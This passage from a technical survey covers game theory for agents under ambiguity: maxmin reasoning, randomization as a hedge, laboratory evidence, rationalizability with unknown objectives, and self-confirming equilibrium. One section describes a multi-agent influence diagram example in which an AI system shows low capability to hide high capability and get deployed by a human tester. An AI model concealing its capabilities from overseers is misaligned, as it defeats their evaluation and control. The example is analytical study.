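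If Column hedges too, it goes to A with probability 2/3, which lies within Row's range. The agents then meet four times in nine, and each averages 2, compared with 1 when both confirm. These policies form an equilibrium under Klibanoff's definition, which requires each policy to be a maxmin best reply and each belief set to contain the other agent's true policy. They are not a Nash equilibrium, because Row could earn an average of 4 by always going to A.

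Mixing two actions helps only when they do badly in different circumstances. In one of Klibanoff's examples, the first action pays 2 if the other agent plays left and 0 if it plays right, while the second pays 0 and 1. Under complete ignorance, playing the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. If both actions paid 1 more whenever the other agent played left, an agent with a precise belief would choose as before, because the bonus doesn't depend on its own action. But the second action would then pay 1 in either case, and a maxmin agent would choose it with certainty. Klibanoff proves that mixing gains nothing exactly when some distribution in the belief set gives the safer action (the one with the higher worst-case expected payoff) its lowest expected payoff, and the other action does no better under that distribution.

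### When every mix is available

Klibanoff shows that if maxmin agents can mix freely in this way, their rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive repeated removal of dominated actions. Whatever the belief set, a dominated action has a lower worst-case expected payoff than the mix that dominates it, so no agent that can play the mix would choose the action. Allowing ambiguous beliefs doesn't rule out any other actions, because agents may still hold precise beliefs.

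Chen and Luo (2012), in *An indistinguishability result on rationalizability under general preferences*, extend this far beyond maxmin. A working version, Chen and Luo (2009), *Rationalizability in general settings*, sets out three conditions. First, the model of preferences must allow an agent that maximizes expected payoff under any precise belief. Second, every agent the model allows must prefer an action that gives a higher payoff in every case. Choquet expected payoff satisfies both, as do several other models. The third condition is on the game. For any two actions and any weights, the agent must have an action whose payoff is at least the weighted average of the two actions' payoffs, whatever the others do. Chen and Luo call such payoffs "concave-like".

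Every model of preference that meets these conditions yields the same rationalizable actions. The first condition keeps every action that some precise belief could justify, and the second eliminates every dominated action. A minimax theorem shows that, in these games, every undominated action could be justified by some precise belief, so the first condition keeps them all.

Allowing every random mix of actions in a finite game meets the third condition, but some games meet it without randomization. In the standard model of firms that compete by choosing quantities, a firm unsure between a high and a low output can produce an amount in between. An agent that sets a quantity may therefore not need to randomize, but an agent that must go to either A or B has no intermediate option.

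Given this result, an observer who sees only actions cannot use the rationalizable set to tell an ambiguity-averse agent from any other. The two can still behave differently given what they believe. With the range above, a maxmin Row strictly prefers to randomize, while an expected-payoff maximizer never strictly prefers to.

### A partial hedge

A coin toss may not remove ambiguity. Calford imagines that one meeting place requires a cocktail dress and the other casual clothes, so Row has to toss the coin and get dressed before setting out. Once dressed, Row is committed to one place and faces the same ambiguity as if there had been no coin.

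Calford takes a formula for such doubts from Saito (2015), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent treats randomization as a hedge. The value of a mix σ is

U(σ) = δ · W(σ) + (1 − δ) · Σₐ σ(a) · W(a),

where σ(a) is the probability of action a and W is the lowest expected payoff over the belief set. The first term takes the worst case of the whole mix. The second takes a separate worst case for each action and then averages them. At δ = 1 the hedge is complete, as Klibanoff assumes. At δ = 0 it is worthless, and the rationalizable set is the same as Epstein's.

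In the meeting game, suppose Row is completely ignorant of whether Column will go to A or B. The mix of 1/3 and 2/3 has a worst case of 2 as a whole, and its parts each have a worst case of 0. With weight δ on the whole, the mix is worth 2δ, while confirming is worth 1. No other mix of the two places is worth more than 2δ, so Confirm is a best reply if δ is at most 1/2. If δ is above 1/2, the mix of 1/3 and 2/3 is better than Confirm whatever Row believes, because the whole always contributes 2δ and the parts never contribute a negative amount. Confirm is therefore rationalizable exactly when δ is at most 1/2.

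This is a threshold for what Row could justify under some belief. With its original range of 0.1 to 0.8, Row values the mix at 2δ + 0.6(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 when δ is above 2/7. For example, if δ is 0.4, Row would randomize, although a more ignorant agent with the same δ would confirm.

Calford proves that lowering δ can add rationalizable actions but never removes any. Lowering δ does not change the value of a single action, and it never raises the value of a mix, because the worst case of a mix is at least as good as the average of its parts' worst cases. An action that beats every mix at one value of δ therefore beats every mix at all lower values. This argument does not cover actions that might be useful only as part of a mix. Calford rules out such actions by extending Pearce's lemma to show that any action in a best mix is also a best reply on its own under some belief set.

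The agents may have different values of δ. If Row's is below 1/2 and Column's is above 1/2, Row can justify all three actions and Column only two, so six joint actions remain possible. An observer who knows neither value has to allow for δ = 0 for both agents, and therefore for all nine joint actions.

### What people do in the laboratory

Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, used a game similar to this one to test the connection between ambiguity aversion and play. Row's payoff is listed first, in Canadian dollars, and the actions are relabeled.

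| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 25, 20 | 14, 12 |
| **Row plays Down** | 14, 20 | 25, 12 |
| **Row plays Safe** | 18, 12 | 18, 22 |

For agents that maximize expected dollars, an equal mix of Up and Down dominates Safe, and only (Up, Left) is rationalizable. If Row is averse enough to risk or ambiguity, all six joint actions are rationalizable.

Each of 206 subjects first chose between two bets. One paid $30 if a red ball was drawn from an urn with five red and five yellow balls, and the other paid $30.10 if a red ball was drawn from an urn of unknown composition. Calford classed subjects who gave up the extra ten cents to bet on the known urn as ambiguity averse, and used another choice to measure risk aversion. He analysed the 116 subjects who had made no mistakes on the comprehension questions and whose risk attitude was clear. In a second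 treatment, 77 Column players saw how an earlier participant had made both choices, then played against that participant.

| Row's measured aversion | Rows who played Up | Columns who played Left after seeing such a Row |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74% | 100% |
| Ambiguity only | 58% | 92% |
| Risk only | 61% | 56% |
| Both | 41% | 30% |

The combined effect of the two attitudes is clear, but the drop from 74% to 58% for ambiguity alone could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Column players reacted strongly to signs of risk aversion and hardly to signs of ambiguity aversion. When 38 others saw only the choice between urns, 96% played Left against a neutral partner and 67% against an averse one. People can evidently use information about how a partner handles uncertainty, though they may find risk aversion easier to interpret.

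In the 2020 paper, Calford uses this game to put limits on δ. Safe is justifiable only if δ is at most 8/11, and 28% of Row players chose it. In a game from an experiment by Kelsey and le Roux, 30% chose an action that requires δ to be at most 4/5. Calford concludes that the choices of about 30% of subjects are inconsistent with a maximal preference for randomization. The other 70% may not have that preference either, since Up is justifiable at any δ.

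The estimate assumes that subjects are rational and value dollars linearly. On risk aversion, Calford notes that only 58% of the ambiguity-averse subjects with low risk aversion played Up, but the 2017 analysis had just 19 such subjects. Of the subjects who showed neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion, 26% did not play Up. No value of δ explains this if subjects' choices between urns reveal their attitudes to partners. Calford suggests that some people find other people more ambiguous than urns.

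Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, instead inferred attitudes from play, and classified 22% of subjects in the main treatment as averse to ambiguity, 46% as neutral and 32% as fond of it. The method relied on subjects' reports of their own beliefs, and according to Calford they had no financial incentive to be accurate. Even so, a model in which every player is averse to ambiguity would describe people poorly.

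*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) tests the hedge more directly. Subjects bet on the colour of a chip drawn from one of two bags. They could win €10 with a bag known to hold one red and one blue chip, or €10.20 with a bag of unknown composition. When subjects made a single choice, 50% took the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag twice, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on blue, and a die determined which choice counted. Choosing the unknown bag both times gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the bag contains, as with Raiffa's coin. Only 25% to 29% chose the known bag both times, whether the die was rolled before or after the draw from the bags. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects therefore appear to have treated the die as a hedge.

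In a follow-up with 215 subjects, the experimenters sometimes filled the unknown bag only after the die roll. In some theories this removes the hedge, because a pessimist may fear that the contents will be unfavourable given the roll. The die still seemed to reduce ambiguity aversion by 11 percentage points, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). Baillon and colleagues also found no sign that subjects randomized in their heads when no die was present.

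### Random draws in software

Many software agents have stochastic policies, meaning they use a random number generator to choose actions. Applying the results above to these agents takes some inference, because the papers are about people and idealized players.

A random policy is not always a hedge. If Row goes to A with probability 0.9, its expected payoff when Column goes to B is only 0.3, which is worse than confirming. Under complete ignorance, mixing between the two places beats Confirm only if Row goes to A with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. Training may leave randomness in a policy for reasons other than hedging, such as exploration, and the resulting probabilities may fall outside this range.

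The draw must also be independent of what the other agent does. If Column can neither observe nor predict it, Row averages 2 whichever place Column chooses, no matter who moves first. If Column can see the draw, Row averages 4 when Column wants to meet and follows Row, but gets 0 when Column wants to avoid Row and goes to the other place. A maxmin Row that cannot rule out a Column that sees the draw and avoids Row gains nothing from randomizing and should confirm.

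Two agents' random choices can be dependent even if neither observes the other. Suppose both run the same random number generator from the same starting value, or seed, and so receive the same number between 0 and 1. Row goes to A if the number is below 1/3 and otherwise to B. Column goes to B if it is below 1/3 and otherwise to A. Each policy looks like a perfect hedge on its own, but the agents always go to different places.

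Even with an independent and private draw, the value of the hedge depends on when the agent calculates the worst case. In a person, δ describes an attitude, but in a program that follows the maxmin rule, the developer in effect sets δ by choosing when the code does this calculation. Code that finds the worst case of each candidate policy before any draw implements δ = 1, and code that finds the worst case of each action separately implements δ = 0.

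An agent that replans can move from the first to the second. Suppose Row adopts the hedge, draws "go to B", and then applies maxmin again to its remaining options. With the original range, going to B has a worst case of 0.6 and confirming guarantees 1, so Row abandons the draw and confirms. If it could randomize again, it would prefer another draw, and the same would happen after that one. Klibanoff discusses this wish to re-randomize and cites the economist Mark Machina's reply that having already borne the risk of one action is a reason to accept the other when the draw selects it. For readers who find this unconvincing, Klibanoff suggests imagining players who can commit to a mix, for example by giving instructions to agents. A software agent would need a similar commitment, such as a rule to carry out the drawn action without evaluating it again.

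## What can agents justify when they do not know what the others want?

So far we have assumed that each agent knows the whole payoff table. Agents from different developers may know only their own payoffs. In the meeting game, Row might know that Column wants to meet and prefers B, but not how much Column minds confirming. Suppose Row knows only that Column gets the same payoff c from confirming whatever Row does, and that c is between 1 and 2.5. Column knows c, and the rest of the table is common knowledge.

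### Removing pairs of objective and action

Row does not know Column's objective, and an action that Column could never justify with one objective may be justifiable with another. The procedure therefore has to remove pairs of an objective and an action, such as "c is 1.2 and Column confirms", rather than actions alone.

Suppose both agents have precise beliefs and maximize expected payoff. If Column thinks that Row goes to A with probability q and otherwise to B, going to A is worth 3q and going to B is worth 6(1 − q). The better of these is always worth at least 2, and it is worth exactly 2 when q = 2/3. So Confirm is a best reply to some belief exactly when c is at least 2. At c = 2.5, for example, Column should confirm whenever q is between 7/12 and 5/6. The threshold of 2 stays the same if Column also allows for the chance that Row confirms.

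The first round removes every pair in which Column confirms with c below 2. It also removes Confirm for Row, which a mix of A and B still dominates. Row cannot rule out that c is 2 or more, so it cannot rule out that Column confirms. That possibility gives Row no new reason to confirm, because if Column confirms, Row gets 2 from going to either place and only 1 from confirming. The procedure stops there. Row's justifiable actions are still A and B, but (A, Confirm) and (B, Confirm) join the four joint actions that survived when Row knew c to be 1. If c is 1.2, a rational Column will never confirm, but Row cannot know this.

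Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, give the general form of this procedure. Each agent has a list of the objectives that it considers possible for the others. An action survives a round if it is a best reply to some belief that gives zero probability to objectives off the list and to pairs already removed. The agent's own probabilities for the objectives on the list make no difference. Even if Row is almost sure that c is close to 1, the procedure lets Row act as if Column were certain to confirm. Bergemann and Morris justify this by supposing that the agents may have information unknown to the observer, which could lead an agent to assign any probabilities to the objectives on its list.

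Even a test this permissive can sometimes rule out all but one action. In one example from the paper, each agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and has a private target in the same range. Its best choice is its own target plus γ times the total amount by which it expects the others to overshoot theirs. With two agents and γ = 1/2, the other agent can miss its target by at most 1, so a rational agent stays within 1/2 of its own. If each knows this about the other, both stay within 1/4. Repeating the reasoning reduces this to 1/8 and so on, so in the limit each can justify only its exact target, even though neither has learned anything about the other's. For n agents, this works when the absolute value of γ is below 1/(n − 1), and otherwise every action survives. With γ = 1/2, it already fails for three agents. Not knowing what others want is therefore harmless when an agent's best action depends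 only weakly on theirs, but in the meeting game, Row's best place to go depends entirely on where Column goes.

### Adding partial knowledge of beliefs

An agent often knows a little about what the others believe, but not enough to assign exact probabilities. For such cases, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2007), in *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*, build on a method from their 2003 paper on rationalization and incomplete information. The modeller first states restrictions, labelled Δ, on beliefs about objectives and actions. A restriction can be as loose as "the second objective is more likely than the third". The procedure then removes every pair of an objective and an action that conflicts with rationality, the restrictions, or common certainty of both.

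In the meeting game, suppose it is commonly certain that Column considers Row at least as likely to go to B as to A. After the first round has removed Confirm for Row, going to B is worth at least 3 to Column, going to A at most 1.5, and confirming at most 2.5, so Column goes to B whatever c is. Row can work this out and goes to B as well, so only (B, B) survives. A loose restriction on Column's beliefs about Row is therefore enough to determine the outcome, even though Row knows no more about c than before.

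The wrong restriction on beliefs can leave agents with no choices they can justify. Suppose Column must also assign a probability of at least one-quarter to Row going to A. Column still goes to B and Row still follows, but Column should then be certain that Row goes to B, which the restriction forbids. Dominiak and Schipper's condition on ambiguity-loving agents failed in the same way.

When agents move in turn, an action can also be evidence about an objective. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a game in which the first agent has one of three objectives, α, β or γ, and either ends the game or continues. If it continues, the second agent chooses a, b or c and wants its choice to match the objective. In one equilibrium the first agent always ends the game, because the second would respond to continuing with a. But a first agent with objective α does better by ending the game, whatever the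 second would choose. So if the first agent continues and the second still believes the first is rational, the second should conclude that the objective is not α. It then has no reason to choose a, and a first agent with objective β or γ should continue.

This inference relies on a short list of objectives. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that if the list of conceivable payoffs is long enough, even slight uncertainty about payoffs makes such reasoning useless. The agents can then justify everything they could justify if they assumed rationality only at the start and drew no conclusions from surprising moves. A long list seems the safer assumption with an unfamiliar AI agent.

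### Listing what is possible

In *Possibilistic Beliefs and Higher-Level Rationality*, Chen, Micali and Pass (2014) use no probabilities; their agents only list what they consider possible. An action is eliminated only if a single other action does strictly better against every pairing of a listed objective with an action that remains for it. This extends Epstein's weakest test to unknown objectives.

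In one example, two players each choose which of two events to attend, and the second player may want to meet the first or to avoid it. The first player gets 2 for meeting at the first event, 1 for meeting at the second, and otherwise nothing. It expects the second player to be at the first event if that player wants to meet, and at the second event if not. Either choice could turn out to be right for the first player, so both are rational.

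Row's Confirm passes this test, as it passed Epstein's, and so does Column's at every value of c in the range. All nine joint actions remain, and telling Row the exact value of c would not remove any of them. The agents need no probabilities and can be completely wrong about one another, but the test excludes very little. The agents in Bergemann and Morris's version start from a similar list but choose as if they had a precise belief, which is why that version excludes Confirm for Row.

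### Beliefs about beliefs

Column's choice depends on what it thinks Row wants, so Row also needs a view of Column's beliefs, of Column's beliefs about Row's beliefs, and so on. An investment game from Bergemann and Morris's paper, with numbers added, shows how much the later steps can matter. Two agents can each invest 1 in a joint project. If the project is good and both invest, each gets back 4. Otherwise, any agent that invests loses its 1. Investing therefore makes sense only if an agent thinks there is at least a one-quarter chance that the project is good *and* the other agent invests.

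Suppose Row and Column are each 90% sure that the project is good, but Row is certain that Column is certain that Row thinks it is bad. Row then expects Column to stay out, because Column would expect Row to stay out. Row should therefore not invest either. Row's mistake about what Column thinks Row thinks is enough to stop a project that both agents favour.

Interim correlated rationalizability, which Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris introduced in 2007, takes this hierarchy of beliefs as given, with an exact probability at every level. An agent's beliefs about the others' objectives, their beliefs and the state of the world must match these probabilities. The agent may believe anything about how the others act, as long as they play only surviving actions. In the investment game, an agent can justify investing only if it gives a probability of at least 1/4 to the project being good, at least 1/4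 to the project being good and the other agent giving that a probability of at least 1/4, and so on. The belief-free version requires only that each of these events be possible. If it is common knowledge that both agents put the chance of a good project at 1%, the belief-free version still permits investing, but the interim version rules it out in the first round.

The same difference appears in the meeting game. If Row gives a probability of 0.1 to c being 2 or more, then under the interim version Row can expect Column to confirm with a probability of at most 0.1. Under the belief-free version, Row can expect any probability up to 1. If Row's belief set instead puts the probability of c being 2 or more between 0.1 and 0.4, the limit is 0.4.

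The concept is called "correlated" because Row may believe that Column's action goes along with the true state of the world even if Column has no information about that state. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, extend the concept to populations so large that no single agent affects the total. They point out that admitting more hierarchies of beliefs into the model can only add justifiable actions. So a modeller who leaves out beliefs that the agents might hold risks excluding things they might do. Battigalli and Siniscalchi raise the related worry that equilibrium predictions are very sensitive to the exact beliefs at higher levels, for which economists struggle to choose numbers that aren't arbitrary.

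### An AI and an overseer in different games

Agents can also disagree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) represents this with multi-agent influence diagrams, or MAIDs. A MAID is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each agent observes before it decides. The paper extends this to a set of MAIDs, one of which is the true model. Each MAID in the set comes with a probability distribution for every agent over the whole set, so it describes both a possible game and what the agents in it believe.

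In one example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI system can display its true capability or the opposite. It gets a payoff of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is testing for honesty, but the AI system models the test as one for dangerous capabilities.

| | The true game | The game in the AI system's model |
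|---|---|---|
| **What the human observes** | True capability and displayed capability | Displayed capability only |
| **Human's payoff from deploying** | 1 if the display is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| **Human's payoff from not deploying** | 0 | 0 |

In the AI system's model, always displaying low capability is a good policy, because a human who saw only the display would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying and would deploy. In the true game, the human can see when a highly capable system is hiding its capability, and refuses to deploy it. The AI system then gets −1, when it would have got 1 by being honest. Each policy is a best reply to its holder's belief, but the two together are not an equilibrium of either game.

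Game theorists usually assume that agents with different beliefs started from one shared prior and updated it on different information. No shared prior fits this example, because the AI system is certain of the wrong model in both diagrams. A shared prior would therefore have to give the true model zero probability, but the human is certain of the true model.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria exist in their framework under standard conditions, but they consider them a poor guide to how agents should act in this setting. In an equilibrium, the human may act at random in a game that exists only in the AI system's model, because the human assigns that game zero probability. But the AI system believes the human is playing that game rationally, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose stopping the hierarchy of beliefs at a finite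 depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats the others' policies as fixed and chooses a best response. The agent one level up responds to that choice, and so on to the top. This method still requires someone to specify the fixed policies. The framework can represent error and disagreement, but each belief in it is a single distribution over diagrams, so it would need to be extended to represent an agent with a belief set.

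### Ambiguous information about a shared payoff

*Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) combines belief sets with higher-order beliefs. In a global game, each agent receives a noisy private signal about a state that affects everyone's payoffs. If the agents don't know how reliable the signals are, they are unsure about the state, what signals the others have seen, and hence what the others will do.

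In Ui's opening example, a very large number of agents can invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and staying out pays 0. The project succeeds only if the state is good and more than two thirds of the agents invest. The state is good with probability 1/2. Each agent gets a signal about the state that is correct with probability p, and the agents know only that p is between 1/2 and 1. They update each possible prior separately and then follow the maxmin rule.

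For an agent with a bad signal, the worst case is that the signal is perfectly reliable. The state would then be bad for certain, so the agent stays out whatever the others do. For an agent with a good signal, the worst case is that signals are uninformative. Half of the others would then have received bad signals and would stay out, and the project would fail for lack of investors. So this agent stays out too, and after two rounds of removal nobody invests.

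Now suppose everyone *knows* that the signals are worthless, so p is exactly 1/2. An agent that expects all the others to invest then has an expected payoff of 0.5 from joining them, and both everyone investing and nobody investing are equilibria. When the agents don't know how good the signals are, the only possible outcome is that nobody invests.

In Ui's general model, each agent invests only if its signal is above some cutoff. When staying out has a constant payoff, the highest equilibrium cutoff under ambiguity equals the highest one at any single level of reliability that the agents consider possible. More ambiguity can therefore only push agents towards the safe action, the one with the constant payoff. Whether this is good depends on which action is safe. Ambiguous news makes a currency crisis less likely, because speculators are safe if they don't attack. It makes a debt crisis more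 likely, because lenders are safe if they withdraw instead of renewing their loans. In the meeting game, the safe action is Confirm.

All of this depends on the agent applying maxmin after the signal arrives. If it instead applied maxmin to whole policies before seeing the signal, its worst case could not be that the signal is perfect when the news is bad and worthless when the news is good.

### Objectives inferred from behaviour

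Row's range for c had no particular source. In practice, an agent might build its list of others' possible objectives by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, meaning its objective, from its behaviour, assuming that behaviour is at least roughly optimal. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the result should be a set of reward functions.

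*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) defines this set for several agents. It starts from the usual definition, in which the feasible set contains every combination of reward functions, one per agent, that would make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium. The paper's example is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare. An observer who sees both hunt the stag can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The other payoffs could be anything. Some feasible rewards make the stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, and others create new equilibria in which one hunts the stag and the other a hare.

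Suppose Row has only ever seen both agents go to A. Then Column's payoff from A must be at least as high as its payoff from B or from confirming, *given that Row is at A*. The objective in the original table fits this. So does one that gives Column a payoff of 3 for going to A, wherever Row is, and 0 for anything else. If Row now commits to B and Column knows it, Column follows under the first objective and Row gets 3, but under the second Column stays at A and Row gets 0.

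The feasible set includes an objective under which Column values every joint action equally. A Column with this objective could justify any action, so Row can never remove any of Column's actions by applying the belief-free procedure to the full set. The set guarantees only that A remains one of Column's best replies as long as Row keeps going to A.

Freihaut and Ramponi narrow the set by assuming that agents are noisy: they choose better actions more often, but not always. The frequencies then carry information about the size of payoff differences. In a game played once, their equation for an agent with policy μ facing a partner with policy ν is

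Σ_b ν(b) · R(a, b) = λ · log μ(a) + constant,

where R(a, b) is the agent's payoff from its action a when the partner does b, and λ is the amount of noise. The left side is the average payoff from a against the partner's *current* policy. That average, up to a constant, is all the observer can recover. Suppose Row goes to A 90% of the time and to B 10%, and the observer somehow knows that going to B is worth 0.6 to Column on average. This fits the original payoffs, 0 if Row is at A and 6 if Row is at B. It also fits a payoff of 2/3 if Row is at A and 0 if Row is at B, which would mean that Column goes to B to get away from Row.

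Additional assumptions about the game can make it possible to identify the objective. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can recover rewards up to a constant in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, if each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the agent's own action and one that depends on the other's. But an agent with such an objective has the same best action whatever the other does, so this assumption removes the problem that Row faces. The observer may also not know how noisy the agents' choices are, and strong preferences with a lot of noise can look like weak preferences with little. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives conditions for recovering both the payoffs and the amount of noise in competitive games, once a convention fixes the overall scale of the payoffs. Where the conditions for a unique answer fail, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive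 Games* (2026) gives a structured set of feasible rewards instead of a single estimate.

An agent that only wants to choose well may not need to know the other agent's exact objective. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it with some noise. They measure the gap between the leader's payoff and the payoff it could have had if it had known the follower's objective. In some games, a leader that has watched the follower respond to only one policy cannot be confident of getting this gap below a certain level, however long it watches.

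The leader can remedy this by varying its policy on purpose. For example, Row could occasionally go to B and see whether Column follows. Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses policies partly to learn from the responses. Its shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

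These guarantees assume that the follower responds to each policy according to its true objective, without considering what the leader will learn from the response. But Column prefers to meet at B, so if it knows that Row is experimenting, it could refuse to follow Row to A until Row concludes that only B will work.

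## Does experience with one another narrow what agents can justify?

Agents that meet repeatedly can compare their beliefs with what happens. If Row goes to A every day and Column is never there, Row can no longer justify going to A by expecting to find Column. But an agent usually sees only the results of its own actions, and some actions reveal very little. Experience can therefore rule out some joint actions, but others, including poor ones, can persist indefinitely.

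### Self-confirming equilibrium

A self-confirming equilibrium is a stable pattern of play in which each agent's action is a best reply to its belief about the others, and that belief fits everything the agent observes. The belief may be wrong about anything the agent does not observe. A Nash equilibrium also requires each agent's belief about the others to be correct. Battigalli described the idea of self-confirming equilibrium in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine did so independently in 1993.

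Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, extend the concept to ambiguity-averse agents. They imagine a large population of agents for each role in a game, randomly paired anew each round. An agent almost never meets the same partner twice, so it has no reason to consider how its action will affect that partner later. After each round it receives feedback, such as its own payoff, and over time it learns how often each kind follows its usual action. Its belief set then contains every distribution of partners' actions that would produce those frequencies. The definition also fits two agents that keep meeting, provided each considers only the current round.

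### The advantage of familiar actions

If feedback includes its own payoff, an agent that has long taken the same action knows that action's average payoff, because every distribution left in its belief set gives the same average. It may know much less about actions it hasn't tried. If the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity, the value of its familiar action doesn't change, and the value of every other action stays the same or falls. So if the familiar action was a best reply, it remains one under the same belief. Battigalli and colleagues therefore find that more ambiguity aversion makes more patterns of play stable.

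In the main example, the first agent guesses which side of a coin the second agent will show. At low stakes, a right guess pays 2 and a wrong guess pays 1. At high stakes, a right guess pays 4 and a wrong guess pays 0. The first agent can also decline to play and take a sure amount, say 1.25. The second agent wants the guesses to be wrong, so in a stable pattern each side comes up half the time at whichever stakes they play.

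If the first agent has a precise belief, it always expects at least 2 from one of the two guesses at high stakes, so only high-stakes play is stable. An agent that is moderately averse to ambiguity can keep playing at low stakes. It knows that low stakes pay 1.5 on average, but it has never seen how its partners behave at high stakes, where its guesses might always be wrong. With the power function used earlier for ambiguity aversion, φ(x) = x^(1/θ), the agent can justify staying at low stakes once θ reaches about 1.42. A maxmin agent that has always declined to play has not seen how partners behave at either level. Its worst-case payoff is 1 at low stakes and 0 at high stakes, so it keeps declining and takes 1.25.

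When agents had no experience to go on, maxmin could rule out an action that milder ambiguity aversion justified, but it cannot do so here. If an untried action is worth no more than the familiar one at a milder level of aversion, its worst case is also worth no more than the familiar one. So every pattern that is stable at a milder level is also stable under maxmin.

All this requires agents to observe their own payoffs. Pozzi (2025), in *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, points out that an altruist may be unable to, since its payoff depends on how others feel. A software agent that aims to satisfy customers but never hears from them has the same problem. Its usual action remains as ambiguous as the alternatives and so loses its advantage.

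### The trap in the meeting game

Suppose Row and Column play the meeting game repeatedly. Each sees only its own payoff, follows maxmin and chooses single actions. An agent that confirms gets 1 whatever the other does, so it learns nothing from its payoff, and its belief set still contains every distribution. Going to A or to B has a worst case of 0, so the agent confirms again. The two can stay at (Confirm, Confirm) forever, although either would get 2 by going to A or B while the other confirmed.

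An agent that goes to a place learns far more than one that doesn't. If Row goes to A, its payoff differs for each of Column's three actions, so Row can tell what Column did. What the agents learn determines which joint actions they can repeat indefinitely.

| Joint action in every round | Who learns what the other does | Stable with precise beliefs? | Stable under maxmin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the same place | Both | Yes | Yes |
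| They go to different places | Both | No | No |
| One confirms, the other goes to a place | Only the one that goes | No | Yes |
| Both confirm | Neither | No | Yes |

Without experience, Epstein's maxmin agents could justify all nine joint actions. Experience removes two, (A, B) and (B, A), the failed meetings that reasoning about rationality could not remove. Agents with precise beliefs are left with only the two successful meetings. In large populations, however, failed meetings can persist. If two thirds of the Row agents and one third of the Column agents go to A, every agent gets 2 on average from going to either place, so no agent has a reason to change, even though pairs miss each other five times in nine.

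Agents cannot escape the trap by reasoning about each other's rationality. If Row always confirms and Column always goes to A, Column gets 2, knows from this that Row confirms, and cannot do better. The same is true if Column always goes to B. So a rational and well-informed Column might bring about either of Row's two worst cases.

Seeing the other's actions does break this pattern, because Row would then know that Column confirms, and would go to A or B and get 2. If Row alone could see the other's actions, Row would move and Column would keep confirming, unable to learn that Row had changed. Formenti (2026) proves in a master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, that more informative feedback never adds stable patterns. If agents observe their own payoffs, and what they learn about others doesn't depend on their own actions, the stable patterns are exactly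 the Nash equilibria, whatever the agents' attitude to ambiguity. In the meeting game, these are the two successful meetings and the mixed pattern in which pairs miss each other five times in nine.

The trap also depends on the agents being unable to hedge. Battigalli and colleagues exclude randomization in their example. If Row can treat a random choice between A and B as a complete hedge, it has no reason to confirm.

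An agent may fall into a trap like this because it considers more possibilities, even if it is no more averse to ambiguity. Pozzi finds that agents that perceive more ambiguity are more likely to stick to past behaviour, and can end up objectively worse off, even if their aversion is mild. In Pozzi's application to contracts, this can shut down a market and leave a lasting shortage of workers or investment. In the meeting game, if a maxmin Row puts the chance that Column goes to A between 0.2 and 0.8, Row goes to A and finds out what Column does. If Row's range is 0.1 to 0.8, Row confirms instead, and nothing it sees afterwards will narrow the range.

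### Looking ahead and moving more than once

An agent that cares about future rounds has a reason to experiment. Suppose Row expects two rounds and believes that Column will take the same action in both, but has no idea which. Suppose also that Row applies maxmin to whole policies, as it would have to in order to accept both of Elga's bets. Confirming twice gives a total of 2. If Row goes to B first, it learns Column's action and can respond to it in the second round. Its total is then 6 if Column goes to either place and 4 if Column confirms, so experimenting has the better worst case.

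Column can reason the same way and go to A first. Each agent then moves to where the other has just been, wrongly assuming that the other will repeat its action. They miss each other twice and both get 0. If Row had allowed for Column changing its action between rounds, maxmin would have required it to confirm both times.

*Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) considers sequential games, in which agents move in turn, and assumes that an agent cannot commit to a whole policy. The agent must predict its own later choices and plan its first move around them. More ambiguity aversion can change those later choices, which may make an untried first move *more* attractive. The set of stable patterns therefore need not grow with ambiguity aversion.

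The paper proves that the set of stable patterns grows with ambiguity aversion if either no agent moves more than once in any possible course of the game, or all agents in the same role act alike and the game contains no chance events. It also proves that anything that can happen in a stable pattern among agents with no ambiguity aversion can still happen when agents are averse to ambiguity. A single round of the meeting game meets the first condition, but a negotiation over several messages usually does not.

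With ambiguity aversion, a modeller cannot reliably avoid the complication by treating each agent's whole policy as one choice made at the start. This shortcut can add outcomes that the sequential game does not support and lose others that it does, so the paper calls it "just wrong" rather than too permissive or too restrictive.

### Doubting the evidence itself

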